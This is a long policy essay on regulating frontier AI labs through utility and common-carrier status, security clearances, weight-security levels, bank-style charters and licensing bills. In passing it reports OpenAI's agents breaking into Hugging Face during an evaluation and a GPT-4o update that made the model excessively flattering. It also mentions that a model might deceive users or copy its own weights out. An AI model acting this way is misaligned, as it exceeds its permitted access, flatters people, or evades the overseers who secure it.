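If a railroad refuses to serve a shipper, the shipper can complain to the Surface Transportation Board. A software company that an AI lab cuts off has no such regulator, and the White House accord gives it no right to sue. Common carrier or utility status would provide a similar remedy. Since *Nebbia*, Congress would not need to show that the labs are monopolies before imposing that status, but market power remains the reason economists find most persuasive.

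### Whether training a model is like laying pipes

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a lab gains customers. Those customers also produce data that the lab can use to improve the model and attract more customers.

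*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extended the argument to the industry's four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud, where they rent out computing power. Many firms offer applications, but these depend on models that few firms can afford to train. ChatGPT, for example, drew on GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's data centers on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese firm TSMC made.

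Narechania and Sitaraman worry about oligopoly as much as monopoly. A handful of firms could overcharge, favor their own products or copy their customers' ideas, and a failure at one of them could disrupt much of the economy. They also argue that AI's pace of change is no reason to delay regulation, because the layers stay much the same as models improve and waiting would give the companies time to gain political influence.

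Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a lab's lead does not last long enough to exploit. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out earlier research, and that other firms can now copy DeepSeek's method.

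There are two arguments that it is cheap to follow the leading labs. One is that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves about every eight months, according to an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. The other is that capability rises slowly with compute, so a lab that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is only somewhat worse.

Suppose a leading lab spends $1 billion on a model, customers buy 500 million units of service a year, and each unit costs $1 to run. One lab serving everyone for a year would spend $1.5 billion. A second lab that trains an equally good model t months later pays, in millions of dollars,

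1,000 × 2^(−t/8).

The table assumes that the second lab then wins half the market for a year.

| When the second lab trains | Its training cost | Added cost, compared with one lab | Price at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | $1,000 million | 67% | $5.00 |
| 6 months later | $595 million | 40% | $3.38 |
| 12 months later | $354 million | 24% | $2.41 |
| 24 months later | $125 million | 8% | $1.50 |

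Under the standard formula, this market is a natural monopoly in every row, because a second training run always adds cost. But the waste and the barrier to entry shrink within months, while a second set of water pipes costs about as much next year as this year. If Ball's faster estimate of efficiency gains is right, the six-month figure falls to $500 million.

The example makes the follower's position look stronger than it is, because the leader has already paid for its model and could cut its price to $1 when a rival appears, as the surviving water company could. That would not deter some followers, which give their models away and hope to earn money in other ways. But a customer who needs the best model today can't wait six months for a follower to match it, so the leader can charge that customer more in the meantime. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) calls this pattern a "serial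 monopoly" and warns that even temporary dominance could matter if the models become essential.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that customers' data protects a leading lab from competitors. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, so engineers who design good problems for a model to attempt matter more than a large number of users. Too much training on users' reactions can also do harm, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for jobs such as an electrician's, which a model may have to practice by directing people in real buildings.

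Their last argument would hold even if AI were a natural monopoly. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that firms innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from an invention for a while. On this view, a lead of several months works like a short patent, and regulating the leader's prices would remove the reward for innovating first.

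### The evidence by late 2026

The market is concentrated. According to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, businesses paying for access to models in 2025 spent 40 percent of the money with Anthropic, 27 percent with OpenAI and 21 percent with Google. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of market shares, and they call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. These three companies alone bring the total to 2,770. But OpenAI had held half the market only two years earlier, and no railroad lost half its freight that fast to a company only a few years old.

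Prices have mostly fallen. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found that Meta's Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as the company's larger Muse Wonder, which scored 44 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*).

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, according to the firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Meta has a more capable version of Muse Wonder than the one the firm tested, but the gap suggests that a rich company can't catch up with the leaders just by spending more. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail by some months.

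That lag may depend partly on the leaders themselves. Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes one American official who sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, following is cheap partly because followers can buy access to the leader's product, and the leader can try to stop selling it to them. Goldstein and Salib's account leaves out this possibility.

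The labs' finances do not look like those of secure monopolists. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, had an operating loss of $567 million, and had committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib had considered training costs small because a $1 billion model could support more than $10 billion of yearly revenue. The new spending commitments are a far larger obstacle for a newcomer, though much of the money will pay for serving customers, a cost that grows with sales.

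Joskow's case for utility regulation also requires long-lived sunk costs. Water pipes last for decades, but a model may be outdated within a year, and the owner of a data center can rent it to someone else. On the evidence so far, the market for models is an oligopoly with quick turnover. The prediction most likely to overturn that judgment is Ramzanali and Rajan's suggestion that a lab whose models improve themselves better than people can might keep its lead for good. The leader's progress would speed up with every generation of models, and the falling costs in the table would not help a follower catch up.

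### Which utility tools suit which layer

In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant ran by default on Claude, for $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the startup's access to Claude models. Anthropic cited limited capacity, but its co-founder Jared Kaplan also told a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". By then Anthropic was selling its own coding assistant, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

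This episode can be explained without a natural monopoly. Windsurf could turn to other models, but its customers had come for Claude, and some left. The harm resembles what the *Lincoln Daily Call* suffered when Western Union charged a rival newspaper less for the same news. Sitaraman points out that much of utility law protects businesses from other businesses, rather than households from high bills.

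Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating businesses, requiring equal treatment and regulating rates, among other measures. Sitaraman also identifies universal access as a historical goal of utility law. The table maps these tools to the four layers.

| Tool | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of customers | Weak case, since buyers can resell chips | Strong case | Strong case for business customers | Little need |
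| Separation of businesses | Possibly from the cloud | From models and applications | From applications | Follows from the other layers |
| Price rules | Poor fit | Workable, since providers meter computing | Poor fit while prices fall | Little need |
| Universal service | Little need | Little need | Possible if access narrows | Free versions already reach many people |

Sitaraman notes that utilities usually sell services rather than goods. A customer can't store or resell a train journey, which gives the railroad power over that customer, but the owner of a chip can resell it. Cloud access to chips, however, is a service. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had put a startup behind the company's partner lab in the queue for leading chips.

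The cloud is the easiest layer of AI to treat as a utility. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, observe that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world market and that computing, unlike a search result, is a uniform product that a company can meter. They would give state utility commissions the power to enforce transparent pricing and equal access. They also object to cloud companies choosing whom to host, as Amazon did when it suspended the social network Parler after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. That suspension was also a safety decision, so the conflict between serving everyone and preventing harm already exists in the cloud, not only in the models that run on it.

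Separation would stop a firm from competing with customers who depend on it. *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI*, a 2024 op-ed by Narechania and Sitaraman, compares separation with the long-standing rule that banks may not run commercial businesses. Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (December 4, 2026) describes a proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal for a similar division in AI. But separation could also limit competition, a problem the Bell breakup did not fully settle. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, and Goldstein and Salib point out that its chips are one of the few challenges to Nvidia. A strict separation rule might have prevented that challenge.

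Price regulation is the part of utility status that fits AI models worst. Falling costs soon made the maximum rates in early railroad charters useless, and a cap based on o3's price would have been irrelevant by the time GPT-5 arrived. Rate-of-return regulation could raise prices. Anthropic's revenue and loss imply operating expenses of about $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the formula regulators used for Bell would have let it collect all of that, which is more than its revenue, plus a return on its investment. A commission could refuse to count research on future models as an expense, but then it would be deciding how fast AI should improve.

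A universal service requirement would change little at present. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot. The requirement would matter if labs reserved their best models for a few large buyers.

Equal treatment remains the most plausible rule for models. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute copies the Communications Act of 1934 in banning "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among similar customers, and it counts the lab's own products and the startups it has invested in as customers. Labs could sell faster service at a higher price, but they could not charge customers for switching to a rival or use customers' private business information to compete with them. They would have to publish their prices and policies on refusing service.

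The draft has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model as a component that uses AI and computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would seem to cover a spam filter. A legislature would need a narrower definition and probably a threshold based on market share or revenue, since a small lab has little power over a customer it drops.

Lawrence draws a lighter remedy from the Carterfone decision. If models had a standard interface, as telephones came to have a standard jack, an application could switch suppliers easily, and a lab would gain less by cutting it off. A standard interface would have helped Windsurf keep running on other models, but it would not have preserved its access to Claude.

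The EU's Digital Markets Act bars large technology platforms from favoring their own services, and de Streel (2026) sees its rules as an emerging form of utility regulation. But Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that the European Commission recently chose not to extend the act to generative AI.

### The duty to serve and the need to refuse

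Equal treatment is a weaker duty than a carrier's duty to accept all lawful traffic. A lab can refuse to provide a nerve agent recipe without discriminating, as long as it refuses everyone who asks. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would let a lab turn away companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on sanctions lists. It also mentions malicious and illegal activity and security incidents, but read literally, that clause means only that the law does not require a lab to protect against them. A lab would want the clause to state that protecting against them is a valid reason to refuse service.

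Full carrier status would create a much sharper conflict, because many requests that labs refuse are lawful. A student may lawfully ask how a virus becomes more contagious or how malware avoids detection. Carrier status would give every customer the access for "all lawful uses" that the Pentagon demanded for itself. A carrier also can't refuse cargo just because it is dangerous, as Union Pacific found when it tried to avoid hauling chlorine.

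Labs only partly meet the common-law test for a carrier. Nearly anyone can open an account on standard terms, which resembles a carrier's offer to serve the public. But the D.C. Circuit required a carrier to serve "indifferently", and labs reserve the right to judge each request. Nie and colleagues note that states trying to classify Google's search engine and social media sites as carriers have met a similar difficulty, because those services adapt what they show to each user. Congress could override the test by statute, as it did for oil pipelines in 1906, so the main question is whether it should.

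The deeper difference, according to Lawrence, is that a telephone network passes along what its customers say, whereas a model produces the content itself. A lab whose model wrote out the steps for making a poison would be less like a railroad carrying chlorine than like the plant that made it, and no one expects a chemical plant to sell to every customer.

The explosives act of 1908 offers a compromise, because it kept the railroads' duty to carry but attached safety conditions. An AI version might require labs to answer ordinary requests from everyone on equal terms. For hazardous work, such as research on dangerous pathogens, a lab would have to check the customer's identity and purpose and keep records. A few requests would be banned for everyone, as liquid nitroglycerin was banned on interstate railroads. Labs could charge extra for the checks, within limits, as railroads may for chlorine.

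This would have a public body, rather than each company, decide what is too dangerous. It would also protect a careful lab from losing customers to a lax one. The Pennsylvania Railroad wanted binding rules for a similar reason. Customers who thought a refusal unreasonable would have somewhere to complain.

The railroad rules, however, relied on truthful labels and on shippers who knew what was in their crates. Someone planning an attack can split the work into a dozen innocent-looking questions and put them to different labs. With no package to open, an inspector can only guess at the person's intentions. Rules for AI labs would also need frequent revision as models gain abilities, and publishing them in detail could show people where to look for weaknesses.

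Carrier law does not help with accidents that don't arise from a customer's request. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a duty to accept or refuse cargo would not have applied.

### Whether a model's answers are the lab's speech

A law that required labs to answer requests would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned the Florida and Texas social media cases to the lower courts, with guidance from the majority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) reports that the majority called the lower court's reasoning in the Texas case wrong and held that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection of posts. Cohn (2024), of the advocacy group TechFreedom, highlights a passage saying that Texas dislikes how platforms moderate and wants "a different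 expressive product". The majority wrote that Texas may not impose that preference.

Barthold (2026) applies this to AI in *AI + 1A*, also for TechFreedom. Barthold argues that a lab expresses itself when it chooses training data, sets the goals of alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and decides what the model will refuse, and that the public has a right to receive information from any source. If Barthold is right, a state could not order Claude to answer a question, just as it could not order a newspaper to print a letter.

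Courts have not gone that far. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back but disagreed about the speech questions (Huddleston, 2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered separately whether a company that hands its moderation to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. Law professors Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein think the idea of editorial discretion distorts the debate over platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025). *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert, 2026) describes how lower courts were still working out what *Moody* meant by June 2026.

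The objection is much weaker against rules on prices, bundling and cutoffs, which do not regulate the content of a model's answers. When the Supreme Court made Western Union treat the *Call* fairly in 1901, it did not regulate the news in the telegrams. Anthropic cut Windsurf's access because of who might own it, and a ban on such cutoffs would not change Claude's answers.

Barthold's theory would also restrict laws that most supporters of carrier status would welcome. If refusals are speech, a state that orders a lab to refuse certain lawful questions is also controlling speech, and the dangerous-goods compromise would need a strong justification in every category. Supporters of neutrality rules can share this concern. Free Press, an advocacy group that has campaigned for net neutrality, told the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026 that the agency has no authority to dictate AI outputs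 (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026, *Comments of Free Press*).

### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer distrusts the regulators themselves. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that markets discover which ideas work, while officials who controlled AI companies would have to guess which firms and designs deserved support. He mainly opposes public ownership and government shareholdings there, and he accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to all businesses. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer (2026) extended the warning to agencies like the Federal Communications Commission, which has used the vague language of telecommunications law to manage markets and speech. An analyst quoted in the testimony thinks the commission can hand out favors almost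 without limit.

Thierer can find good support in the history of utility regulation. The FCC upheld Bell's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, and the Interstate Commerce Commission approved nearly every telephone merger it reviewed. But in 1968 the FCC opened Bell's network to other companies' equipment. The agencies did more harm when they managed a monopoly than when they kept a bottleneck open to competitors. Goldstein and Salib make a similar distinction. They argue that supervising one approved company's prices and quality would be a "disaster" for AI, because even experts can't predict which research will work. They see less conflict between their argument and measures that add competition.

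Thierer's fear of favoritism also applies to the present arrangement. The administration already asks labs to delay or narrow their releases under a framework it has not published. A neutrality statute with published terms that a customer like Windsurf could enforce in court would give officials less room for favoritism.

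## Would cleared-contractor status fit frontier labs?

Frontier labs already do classified work. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (DefenseScoop, 2026). In May 2026 it expanded classified work with eight companies. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the new agreements cover networks for Secret material and for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic was not among the eight, although Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir.

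OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that under its terms it delivers its models through the cloud, keeps control of its safety systems and has "cleared OpenAI personnel" involved. Those employees work with government staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

Clearance of this kind covers the government's data and the people who handle it, but mostly leaves out the offices where a lab trains its next model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting company and personal clearances to protect what the lab itself makes, including its model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

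### The secret belongs to the lab

The clearance process starts when the government wants to share classified information with a firm, so a lab that does no government work has no sponsor. Such a lab could train the most dangerous model in the country and stay outside the program, while a lab with a mediocre model would enter once an agency offered it a classified contract.

Revoking clearance would also be a poor penalty for a lab. A contractor that loses its clearance gives up the government's documents, but a lab owns its weights, so the government would have nothing to ask for back. It would need a power that the clearance rules don't provide, such as ordering the lab to stop training or delete a model.

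Congress could fix this by letting an agency bring a lab into the clearance system because of what its models can do. The executive branch would struggle to do so alone, since the 1959 ruling in favor of the engineer William Greene requires clear authorization for such a program.

### Managers, investors and reports

A large American lab could easily meet most of the management requirements, such as having citizens serve as senior official, security officer and head of the insider-threat program. Google DeepMind is a harder case because its headquarters are in London. The program clears premises only in the United States and its territories, so it could cover Google's American offices but not the researchers in Britain.

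Foreign investors raise a problem of timing. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible for clearance until it has put remedies in place. That would delay a sensor maker's contract, but a lab already has its weights, so finding it ineligible would leave a foreign-influenced company holding what the rule is meant to protect. The remedies themselves, such as a board resolution that shuts a passive shareholder out of sensitive work, would suit a lab well enough.

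Reporting spying attempts to the government would help labs most. Gekker and colleagues observe that when one lab discovers an attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Clearance would also let officials show labs classified intelligence about the attackers.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, offers similar help without requiring a clearance. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The help includes threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint exercises that test a lab's defenses.

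The reporting duty would be heavier for individual employees. The Department of Defense requires cleared contractor staff to report foreign travel and contacts. In a lab where many researchers have parents and former classmates abroad, those researchers could have to report much of their private lives.

### How many researchers the rules would exclude

Clearance would hurt hiring most, because the rules exclude nearly all non-citizens from classified work. No lab publishes the share of its researchers who are foreign nationals, but other sources cover related groups. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a national estimate for leading researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*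 (2025) covers the 11 people Meta named for its superintelligence lab. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* counts holders of the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers, in the whole AI workforce.

| Group | What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers in the United States, July 2023 (Just Security) | Born or educated abroad | About 70% |
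| Authors at the 2019 conference who worked in the United States (Sheehan and Zhuang) | First degree from another country | About 69%, including 27% from China |
| Researchers named for Meta's new lab (The Star) | Immigrants | 11 of 11, seven born in China |
| Whole American AI workforce (Economic Innovation Group) | H-1B visa holders | 4.3% |

None of these figures measures citizenship among researchers. Many immigrants have become citizens, and some people with foreign degrees are American. If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them born or educated abroad, and half of those 700 are citizens, the other 350 could not get a clearance. The true number could be well above or below that, but a rule that excluded even a fifth of a lab's researchers would change what the lab could do.

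Permanent residents would lose most from a switch to clearance. Export law treats a green-card holder like a citizen, but the clearance rules don't.

Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open models. A rule barring all 100 to keep know-how from the ten would also have excluded the 87 from American institutions.

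Labs had a preview in June 2026, when the export directive led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign employees as well as its customers. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. The legal reach of such a ban is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that letting a foreigner use a model may not count as "releasing" technology to that person, except perhaps for employees who work directly with the weights.

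Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defense and semiconductor firms already use to manage foreign employees. A lab would base the depth of each person's vetting on what they can access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a screening against government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about their travel, finances and continuing ties to certain countries. The few who could move the model weights would face checks similar to those for a security clearance. Because a model can produce controlled information on demand, the lab would also log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

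Some cases would remain difficult. The government's policy under the rules for military technology is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab would probably have to keep them out of weapons-related testing. California law also makes it hard to check applicants for ties to foreign spies, because an applicant can usually ask for a copy of the report when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate them.

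Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation. Researchers would then face evidence they could not see, as Greene did. The hearing rights that followed Greene's case would not cover an informal recommendation to a private employer unless Congress extended them.

### Whether a lab can keep its weights from a state

The usual yardstick is a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular, a firm whose chief executive was a co-author.

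| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met level 3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate, since labs don't state their levels publicly, that most frontier labs are at the end of level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Neither judgment rests on a published audit, but both suggest that an intelligence agency determined to steal a lab's weights would probably succeed.

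Gekker and colleagues expect reaching level 5 to take at least five years. A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the labs wants labs to have the option of level 5 security by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

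The draft copies much of the clearance system. Buildings would follow the construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Staff would be sorted into five sensitivity tiers, with those in the upper tiers reporting foreign contacts and travel. Only people in the top tier could enter the most protected areas unescorted, and at least two at a time. The company's own chief security officer would approve the buildings. Its background questionnaire would follow the government's form but draw on sources a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help.

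Another safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the lab time to notice. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft also cuts the protected network off from the internet, so a lab could not serve the public from it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab whose most valuable model does AI research internally. Level 5 would fit that lab better than one that earns its money from a public chatbot.

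Ideas are harder to guard than files. A training technique can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. Protecting these ideas from states would require government-standard vetting, as well as restrictions on researchers' travel and reviews of what they publish.

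### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 fits the labs' situation better than facility clearance does, because it made information secret regardless of who produced it. A similar law for AI could cover a lab with no government contract. It could even cover a model's output. If a model worked out a bomb design for a user, the answer would arguably already be Restricted Data under the wording of the 1946 act.

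Nuclear weapons were a narrower subject than AI. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares technologies by how easily outsiders can tell civilian uses from military ones. Nuclear technology has fairly distinct uses in power and weapons, and inspectors can trace uranium. By contrast, an AI model that helps diagnose patients could be adapted to triage the wounded on a battlefield, and further training for a new purpose costs far less than building the model.

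Classification is hard to apply to a model's weights. An official can mark a warhead drawing secret and leave the engineering textbook alone, but the weights hold a model's ability to tutor schoolchildren in the same files as its knowledge of viruses, so a secrecy rule would have to cover all of it or none. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison more convincing for hardware, because many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies.

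Legal secrecy would change little about what other scientists can read from labs that already keep their weights private. It would burden developers that publish their weights, and everyone if the law also covered ideas. A graduate student who found a better way to train models might then be unable to publish it or discuss it with a foreign classmate.

Secrecy would also achieve less than it did in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a sample from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 28 percent of authors were at Chinese institutions and 42 percent at American ones. Researchers abroad could rediscover much of what American law made secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a more workable division, in which a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

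### A guard, a customer and a regulator

The danger of theft is the best argument for bringing labs closer to the clearance system. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer, convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who got American technology jobs under stolen identities. Ordinary background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. The government already has investigators who look into debts and foreign ties, and inspectors who know how to examine secure buildings.

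Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs and would gain from several of the paper's recommendations. The paper, which independent reviewers checked, discloses this. The experts it surveyed ranked government background checks tenth for value relative to effort and left them out of the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules can slow research and put off talented people.

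Clearance is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because a security inspection would not test whether the model might deceive its users. Security does help with one safety problem, since a network that keeps spies from taking the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but their draft leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version. Some security rules could even make safety worse, because the reviews that stop an employee from publishing a trade secret could also stop a warning about a dangerous model.

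The last difficulty is who would run the system. The Defense Department inspects most cleared companies, and it is also a customer that has already excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If a lab needed a clearance to train frontier models, the department could threaten the lab's whole business instead of one line of work. The lab would have little recourse, because courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

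The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power while also regulating reactors. Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it could not do both jobs well.

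## Would charters, resident examiners or public ownership fit better?

Bank supervision mostly avoids the conflict that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, doesn't rely on banks as suppliers, and its main job is to decide whether they are sound.

Since 1863 a company has needed a federal charter to operate as a national bank. Its founders must show the Comptroller's office that they have enough capital, competent managers and a workable business plan. Examiners then read the bank's loan files, check whether it could absorb losses and rate its condition. They do this at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and healthy. At the largest banks, resident examiners stay all year. They can see any record and question any employee, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them faces up to five years in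 prison. The office can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its managers or close it.

Unlike a facility clearance, a charter doesn't depend on government contracts. Even a lab that owns its own weights would have to stop operating if it lost its charter. Resident examiners would also see what the lab does between releases.

But bank examiners can measure how much a bank can lose before its depositors are at risk. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of its shareholders' money can lose $8 first, and regulators can require a larger shareholder stake. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the danger of an AI model. Good numbers also don't guarantee action. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review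 that supervisors had not done enough to get the bank to fix the problems they found.

### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, wants to extend this system to AI. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a National AI Charter Act that would combine bank charters with the kind of testing the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. The act is still an outline, not yet a bill.

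Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify the company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown of a system already in use.

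Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena reports that Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to divest one of the two. A chartered company also could not operate in search or social media, so Google and Meta would apparently have to give up either their AI labs or the businesses that pay for them.

The $1 billion threshold is based on what investors think a company is worth. If an investor pays $50 million for 5 percent of a startup, the startup is worth $1 billion on paper. It would then need Congress's approval, possibly before it had a product or a customer.

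Congress has little time for such votes. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The history of banking also counts against the idea. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures chartered banks one at a time, and promoters lobbied and sometimes bribed legislators. New York moved away from that system in 1838 by opening banking to anyone who met fixed conditions. The charter authority could likewise grant charters to AI companies of any size that met fixed conditions.

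The ten-year term also has a precedent in national banks, which first received twenty-year charters. Congress made them perpetual in 1927. A fixed term forces a review that an agency might otherwise put off. But lenders would charge more to finance a data center if its main tenant might lose the right to operate, and the tenant would have a strong reason to win favor with whoever votes on the renewal.

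Jayapal's outline doesn't define "AI company". Well over a thousand American companies are worth more than $1 billion, and many of them build some AI for their own use. If the term included a supermarket chain that uses AI to predict its own sales, the chain would need a charter and would have to leave retail, since chartered companies could not own retail businesses. If the term covered only firms that train frontier models, the charter requirement would miss many of the chatbots and surveillance tools that Jayapal wants to control.

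Other conditions are nearly as open-ended. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the system would ban models whose risks include helping to "facilitate crime". Read literally, that would ban any model that can write a convincing email, since such emails can be used for fraud.

Bank regulators can also close a company more easily than AI regulators could. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually sells its deposits to another bank within days, and customers keep their money. An AI company's customers might depend on a model that nobody else can lawfully run, and someone would have to guard the model's weights after the staff left. Without a plan for these problems, regulators would find it hard to order a shutdown, and companies would know that.

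### Licensing the model

Several bills would treat AI models in a way similar to new drugs, which the government licenses one at a time before anyone can sell them. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

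By December 2026 Congress had three stronger proposals. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets off a review | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Development of an advanced model | Independent organizations | Government may block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
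| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Plan to release an advanced model | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
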